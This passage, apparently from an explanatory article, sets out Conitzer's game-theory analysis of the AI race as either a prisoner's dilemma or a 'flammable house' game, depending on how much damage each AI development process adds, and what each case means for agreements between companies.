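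| Damage r | Does a second process add damage? | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | 0 | Start |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | 0 | Start, though both would be better off if neither did |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 | Don't start |
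| 3/2 | No | −1/2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 | Do whatever the other does |

With r = 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by starting a process, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. The AI race, which many people describe this way, fits the description only if the damage from one process is less than the benefit to the player who starts it. With r = 3/2 and damage that adds up, starting is a mistake even if the rival has already started.

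In the last row, either process would cause the same disaster, so the second does no further harm. Conitzer thinks this is closer to the common argument that a rival will go ahead anyway, so one might as well get the benefits too. He compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is already burning candles, the other loses nothing by lighting some too, but both would be safer if neither lit any.

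The truth probably lies between the two assumptions about damage. With r = 3/2, following a rival is worthwhile only if the second process adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

The kind of game also determines what an agreement would need. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so the agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, a company that can confirm its neighbour has lit no candles has no reason to light its own, so reliable inspection may be enough. Conitzer worries that nobody understands the risks well enough to say how large r is.
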